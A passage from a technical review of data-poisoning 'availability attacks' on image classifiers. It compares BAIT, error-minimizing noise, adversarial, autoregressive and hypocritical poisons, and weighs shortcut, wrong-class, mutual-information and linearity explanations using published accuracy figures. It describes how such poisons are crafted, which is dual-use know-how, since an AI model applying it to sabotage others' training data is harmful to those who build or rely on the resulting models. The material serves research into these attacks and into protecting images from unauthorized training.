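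BAIT borrows from the class-targeted attack. The poisoner designs one pattern per class and adjusts it until the surrogate assigns pictures of *other* classes to that class. The pattern for "dog", for example, has to make the surrogate classify pictures of ships as "dog". The poisoner then adds this pattern to the published pictures of dogs, which are labeled "dog". Every pattern in the published data therefore matches the class of its image, whereas an adversarial poison adds patterns of a wrong class. BAIT's patterns work as markers strong enough to override what the picture shows, and clean test images lack them.

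In 2021, Wang's group found that random or least likely target classes did not produce an effective poison, yet Li and colleagues use such targets successfully in BAIT. The results are compatible because the choice of target in BAIT only determines which pictures the poisoner uses to train each pattern. Each pattern keeps the same label throughout, so BAIT retains the consistency that Wang's group found necessary.

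Neither of the 2026 studies of pretrained victims tested an adversarial or a hypocritical poison in these comparisons, so it is unknown whether the adversarial poison keeps its lead over error-minimizing noise. It may do well, because adversarial examples often transfer to other networks. If a pretrained network already detects ship features in a perturbed dog, fine-tuning will connect those features with the label "dog". But pretrained early layers might filter out the fine detail the adversarial poison depends on, and then it would fail as well.

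Error-minimizing noise protects images poorly against a scraper who starts from ImageNet weights, especially if the scraper also compresses the images. Li and colleagues combined ImageNet weights with JPEG at several quality settings. At quality 90, the noise held accuracy to 68.22%, compared with 82.64% for clean images. At quality 10, the network reached 74.46% with the noise and 73.95% with clean images, so the noise gave no protection. BAIT kept accuracy at 27.48% or below down to quality 20, but at quality 10 the network reached 68.08%. Compression that harsh visibly damages the pictures, and it lowered the accuracy of a network trained on clean images by about ten points.

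## Whether all these poisons work for the same reason

Grayscale conversion undoes error-minimizing noise but leaves the class-targeted adversarial poison intact. A small fully connected network learns normally from the adversarial poison but not from the noise. The two poisons could still work the same way, through perturbations that differ only superficially. Researchers have offered two main explanations, which lead to different predictions about how a victim model behaves on clean images.

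Fowl and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations contain real features of a class other than the one the image is labelled with, so training on the poison is much like training on mislabelled images.

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) propose that error-minimizing noise, adversarial poisons and two other kinds of poison all work by creating shortcuts. Image classifiers were already known to rely on shortcuts. For example, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may use the grass to recognise them, and fail when the grass is missing. A perturbation could act like the grass, since it predicts the label in the training set but is missing from ordinary photographs. But grass is visible, so the researchers had to show that networks would also rely on a pattern too faint for people to see.

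### Linear separability

Yu and colleagues tested how simple the patterns are by training two small models to predict an image's class from its perturbation alone. They first turned each perturbation into a vector of unit length. One model was a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight for each class and adds up the results. The other was a two-layer network. The table shows how much of its training data each model could fit.

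| Training data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepConfuse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Untargeted adversarial poison | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A perfect fit means that the perturbations are linearly separable, which would not be expected if their labels were random. A linear classifier can usually fit random labels only while there are fewer than about two points per input value. With 3,072 input values, that limit is about 6,100 points, and here there are 50,000 perturbations. Yu and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the perturbations were separable only because most surrogates use an activation function that makes them piecewise linear. With a smooth activation function, the linear classifier still fitted 92.7% of the untargeted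 perturbations and all of the class-targeted ones and the error-minimizing noise.

They then built a separable poison without using any images or networks. They drew random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, with one corner for each class, and turned each point into a pattern of flat 8-by-8-pixel blocks. They scaled the patterns down to a typical change of about 6 levels out of 255 and added them to the images. Generating the poison for CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimizing noise or adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached 13.54% accuracy. Without the blocks, random flips and crops destroyed the pattern, and the victim learned well.

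The synthetic poison is good evidence that a simple, meaningless pattern can ruin a classifier. Yu and colleagues go further and call linear separability the "workhorse" of availability attacks in general. But the wrong-class account also implies separable perturbations. A class-targeted attack pushes every dog image towards the same class, such as cat, so the perturbations on dogs resemble one another and a linear classifier can easily label them "dog", whether the shared pattern is a real cat feature or meaningless noise. The lower figure for the untargeted poison fits the argument about consistent targets.

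The two accounts disagree about whether clean images contain the same patterns, and a test on perturbations alone cannot settle that.

### Poisons that are not linearly separable

In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the measurement with more poisons and found an exception. Autoregressive noise computes each pixel of a perturbation from its neighbours, using a different rule for each class. A linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of these perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the poison reached only 13.77% accuracy, so linear separability is not necessary for a poison to work. A two-layer convolutional network can still tell the patterns apart, so the researchers suggest that "simple" may describe effective perturbations better than "linearly separable".

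They also fitted linear classifiers to the complete poisoned images, which are closer to what a victim trains on. The table lists these results with three others for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Poison | Linear fit to the perturbations | Linear fit to the poisoned images | Victim's clean accuracy | Clean accuracy after projection | Clean accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
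| Class-targeted adversarial | 100% | 62.40% | 7.96% | 14.74% | 69.99% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 100% | 100% | 24.56% | 65.17% | 39.56% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 100% | 100% | 14.49% | 89.98% | 34.09% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 53.97% | 13.77% | 13.03% | 58.73% |

Projection is a way to remove linear patterns. The victim first trains a linear classifier on the poisoned images, which gives one weight vector for each of the ten classes. It then removes from every image the part that lies along those vectors,

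$$x_r=x-QQ^{\top}x,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the ten weight vectors. Training on the remainder almost completely undid class-wise error-minimizing noise and did a good deal against the sample-wise kind. It barely helped against the adversarial poison. On clean images, projection lowered accuracy only from 94.37% to 90.16%.

Projection failed against the adversarial poison because the linear classifier mostly learned the visible content of the images. Its weights resembled those of a classifier trained on clean data, so projection removed the wrong thing. This failure does not prove that the poison's patterns are complicated, but it does mean that a deep network picks up something in the poison that a linear classifier largely misses when the pictures are present. Zhu and colleagues make a similar objection to the linear version of the shortcut account,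 noting that linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images still reach more than 30% accuracy on clean ones, while deep networks can fall to about 10%.

The two main poisons differ more clearly in the last column. Retraining the last layer recovers useful features after the adversarial poison, but after either kind of error-minimizing noise the accuracy is about the same as for an untrained network (35.97%). The same contrast appears on SVHN, where the retrained network reached 87.06% after the adversarial poison and 26.76% after sample-wise error-minimizing noise, compared with 32.05% for an untrained one.

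Random class-wise noise again weakens this evidence for the wrong-class account. On CIFAR-100, networks trained with that noise had slightly more recoverable accuracy (47.41%) than networks trained with the adversarial poison (44.37%).

### What each account predicts for clean images

Suppose a victim relies entirely on a pattern that clean images lack. Its answers to clean images are then unrelated to their true classes. Let $q_c$ be the share of images for which it answers class $c$. In a test set with ten equally common classes, its accuracy is

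$$\sum_{c=1}^{10}\frac{1}{10}\,q_c=\frac{1}{10}.$$

According to the shortcut account, a victim network that has learned only the shortcut should score 10%, which is chance, even if it calls every picture a truck. If it has also learned some visible content, it should do better, so accuracy should not fall below chance. Errors may be spread over all classes or concentrated in a few, but the true class should not determine which wrong answer the network gives.

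On the wrong-class account, clean images do contain the patterns, and the patterns point to wrong labels. Suppose that the victim follows them on a share $a$ of clean images, recognises the visible content on a share $b$, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$b+\frac{1-a-b}{10},$$

which is below 10% exactly when $a>9b$. With a class-targeted poison, the errors should also follow the attacker's permutation in reverse.

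The results for adversarial poisons fit the wrong-class prediction. The class-targeted poison of Fowl and colleagues left a ResNet-18 with 7.25% accuracy, so by this formula the network must have followed the misleading features on at least 27.5% of clean images. The untargeted poison left 6.25% accuracy, which raises the minimum to 37.5%. Both Fowl's group and Chen and colleagues also found that the poisoned networks confused classes in the predicted direction.

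The higher accuracies in some reruns, such as 11.21% and 19.11%, are consistent with the account. To fall below chance, a victim that recognises only 5% of images by their content must follow the wrong features on more than 45%.

Error-minimizing noise fits the shortcut prediction. In the experiments with a ResNet-18 on a fully poisoned CIFAR-10, without countermeasures, accuracy ranged from about 14% to 33%, always above the 10% expected by chance. Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that networks trained on such noise use it to predict the label. They added perturbations chosen at random from the training set to clean test images and measured how often the network predicted the perturbation's class. It did so 99.52% of the time after training on autoregressive noise and 96.36% after training on their own poison, PIL. They also report a relatively high rate for error-minimizing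 noise.

A network that learned the shortcut in PIL's poisoned images was very uncertain about clean images and assigned most of them to a few classes, such as "car", "bird" and "truck".

One set of results seems to break the rule, but probably only because each network gave the same answer for every image. The synthetic poison of Yu and colleagues contains no real features, yet on SVHN it left a ResNet-50 with 7.8% accuracy and a DenseNet-121 with 9.7%. The SVHN test set is unbalanced, so a network that always answered "7" would score 7.8%, and one that always answered "4" would score 9.7%.

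DeepConfuse is a more serious exception to the shortcut account. Its CIFAR-10 perturbations are perfectly separable, and models trained on them score well above chance. But on MNIST, Feng and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.25%, far below chance, which requires errors that depend on the true class. They trained their noise generator specifically to make a victim model misclassify clean images. Linearly separable perturbations can therefore also mislead a model, and their separability does not imply that their patterns are absent from clean images.

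The two main poisons also differ in when they affect training. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the changes that a batch of clean images and its poisoned version would make to the network, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the first epoch, the similarity was 1.000 for the class-targeted adversarial poison and −0.117 for error-minimizing noise. By the tenth, it was close to zero for both. This supports the explanation that networks trained on the adversarial poison reach high peak accuracy because they learn from the visible content first.

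### A fall in mutual information

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to explain all the poisons with a single quantity. Zhu and colleagues claim that every effective poison lowers the mutual information $I(Z,Z')$ between the features $Z$ that a network computes from clean images and the features $Z'$ that it computes from poisoned ones. Mutual information measures how much you learn about one variable by knowing another, and it is zero when the two are independent.

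Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so Zhu and colleagues reduced the features to single dimensions before estimating it with a histogram. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends. The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. MI-UE is a poison they designed to lower the mutual information.

| Perturbation | Estimated mutual information | Victim's clean accuracy |
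|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7122 | 94.45% |
| Random noise | 0.6747 | 94.11% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 0.6400 | 24.17% |
| Adversarial poison | 0.5871 | 11.21% |
| Autoregressive noise | 0.5622 | 17.41% |
| MI-UE | 0.4969 | 9.95% |

Zhu and colleagues tested adversarial poisons, and mutual information ranks them correctly relative to error-minimizing noise. Across all ten kinds of perturbation in their comparison, the rank correlation between lost mutual information and lost accuracy is 0.78. Part of this comes from the two extremes, random noise and their own poison, and without them the correlation is about 0.57. One mismatch is autoregressive noise, which has lower mutual information than the adversarial poison but reduces accuracy less.

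They also changed the mutual information directly, which is better evidence than a correlation. Adding a penalty on mutual information while crafting the adversarial poison lowered its estimated value from 0.5871 to 0.5183 and the victim's accuracy from 11.21% to 10.01%. With error-minimizing noise, the same penalty lowered the victim's accuracy much more, from 24.17% to 15.62%.

To make a poison without estimating mutual information at every step, Zhu and colleagues turn to covariance. Their argument rests on the identity

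$$I(Z,Z')=H(Z')-H(Z'\mid Z).$$

The entropy $H(Z')$ measures how spread out the poisoned features are, and $H(Z'\mid Z)$ is the spread that remains once the clean features are known. Suppose that the poisoned features of class $y$ roughly follow a normal distribution in $k$ dimensions with covariance $\Sigma_y$. The entropy of that distribution is

$$\tfrac12\log\big((2\pi e)^k\det\Sigma_y\big),$$

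which falls as the features of a class move closer together. Zhu and colleagues treat $H(Z'\mid Z)$ as a constant once the poisoning method and the training algorithm are given. Packing each class more tightly should then lower the mutual information. MI-UE does this by making the features of images in the same class more alike, while keeping different classes apart.

The weak step in this argument is treating $H(Z'\mid Z)$ as a constant. If a poison halved every feature, the covariance would shrink, but $H(Z'\mid Z)$ would fall by as much as $H(Z')$, so the mutual information would stay the same. The covariance argument is a reasonable guide to designing a poison, and MI-UE works well, but the argument does not prove that tight classes cause the loss of information.

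Mutual information also cannot explain accuracy below chance, because it does not depend on which label goes with which feature. Renaming the classes in a training set does not change the network's features, and so does not change $I(Z,Z')$, but it can change accuracy a great deal. By Nakkiran's symmetry, the mislabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues give 43.7% accuracy under one naming and an implied 16.2% under the other. A complete loss of information would leave a victim at chance, as MI-UE does, rather than below it.

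### Perturbations that make networks more linear

Liu and colleagues propose that poisons make a deep network behave like a linear classifier, which is too simple to learn much about photographs. They built PIL on this idea, using a linear classifier trained on clean images as the surrogate. The poisoner optimises each perturbation for two goals. The linear classifier should predict the correct label from the perturbation alone, and it should fail to identify the class from the perturbed picture's ordinary content. The first goal accounts for nearly all of the poison's effect. A ResNet-18 trained with flips and crops reached 13.12% accuracy when the poison was made for the first goal alone, and 90.71% when it was made for the second alone.

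To measure linearity, Liu and colleagues used the single-step attack, which relies on a network's loss changing in a straight line as the image changes. It should therefore work best on networks for which this is nearly true. They trained one network on a half-poisoned CIFAR-10 and another on the clean half alone, then compared how much accuracy each lost under the attack. With a step of 1/255, the network trained with the class-targeted adversarial poison lost 48.63 points and the clean one lost 23.19. The difference of 25.44 points was the largest among the eight poisons compared. It was 13.37 points for error-minimizing noise and positive for all the others.

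The test therefore includes adversarial poisons, but it has several problems as an explanation of their strength:

- The half-poisoned network still had 89.79% accuracy on clean images, so the experiment measured linearity in a network that the poison had not ruined.
- The effect came and went with the share of poisoned data. At 30%, the network trained with the adversarial poison lost 28.03 points and the clean one 28.10.
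- A network that relies on non-robust features is also easy to fool with a small step. The wrong-class account predicts the same vulnerability without any increase in linearity.

Even if the measure is sound, linear behaviour alone would not produce accuracy below chance. Liu and colleagues say that a purely linear classifier reaches around 40% on CIFAR-10. To fall below chance, the network would also have to be wrong in a consistent direction, which the hypothesis does not explain. Their networks trained on class-targeted poison scored 19.11%, which is above chance, but the self-ensemble poison pushed accuracy below chance, to 8.94%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that low accuracy need not mean the network has learned nothing, and they cite the self-ensemble method, which maps one class to another, as an example.

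### Where hypocritical perturbations fit

The wrong-class account does not apply to hypocritical perturbations, because the features they strengthen match the label. The shortcut account applies only partly, because these features also occur in clean images, though much more faintly.

The two-class model of Tao and colleagues, with one strong feature and $d$ weak ones, makes it possible to compare the three situations. Let $\eta$ be the mean of the weak features in clean images of class $+1$ and $m$ their mean in the poisoned training set. If the poison leaves the strong feature alone, the victim's clean accuracy is

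$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+d\,\eta\,m}{\sigma\sqrt{1+d\,m^2}}\right).$$

The product $\eta m$ determines the outcome. It is positive for a hypocritical poison, negative for an adversarial one that reverses the weak features, and zero for a shortcut, which has no counterpart in clean images. The table uses $\sigma=0.5$ and a shift of 0.3, and chance accuracy is 50%.

| Poison | $\eta$ | $m$ | Clean accuracy, $d=400$ | Clean accuracy, $d=10{,}000$ |
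|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypocritical | 0.01 | 0.31 | 76% | 98% |
| Shortcut | 0 | 0.30 | 63% | 53% |
| Adversarial | 0.01 | −0.29 | 48% | 3% |

With more weak features, the shortcut victim's accuracy approaches chance, the adversarial victim's falls far below chance, and the hypocritical victim's recovers. This theoretical model is too simple to give realistic numbers, but the order of the three accuracies matches the experiments with ordinary training.

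However, the boundary with shortcuts is not sharp. A hypocritical perturbation shared by a whole class does nearly as much damage as a random pattern, even though it comes from real features. The victim model apparently does not use the weaker, more varied version of those features in ordinary photographs.

None of the studies of separability, mutual information or linearity appears to have included a hypocritical poison with a fixed surrogate, which would be a useful test of the mutual-information account in particular. Exaggerating the features of each class probably packs each class more tightly. If the covariance argument is right, that should make a strong poison, but hypocritical perturbations are the weakest of the three types under ordinary training.
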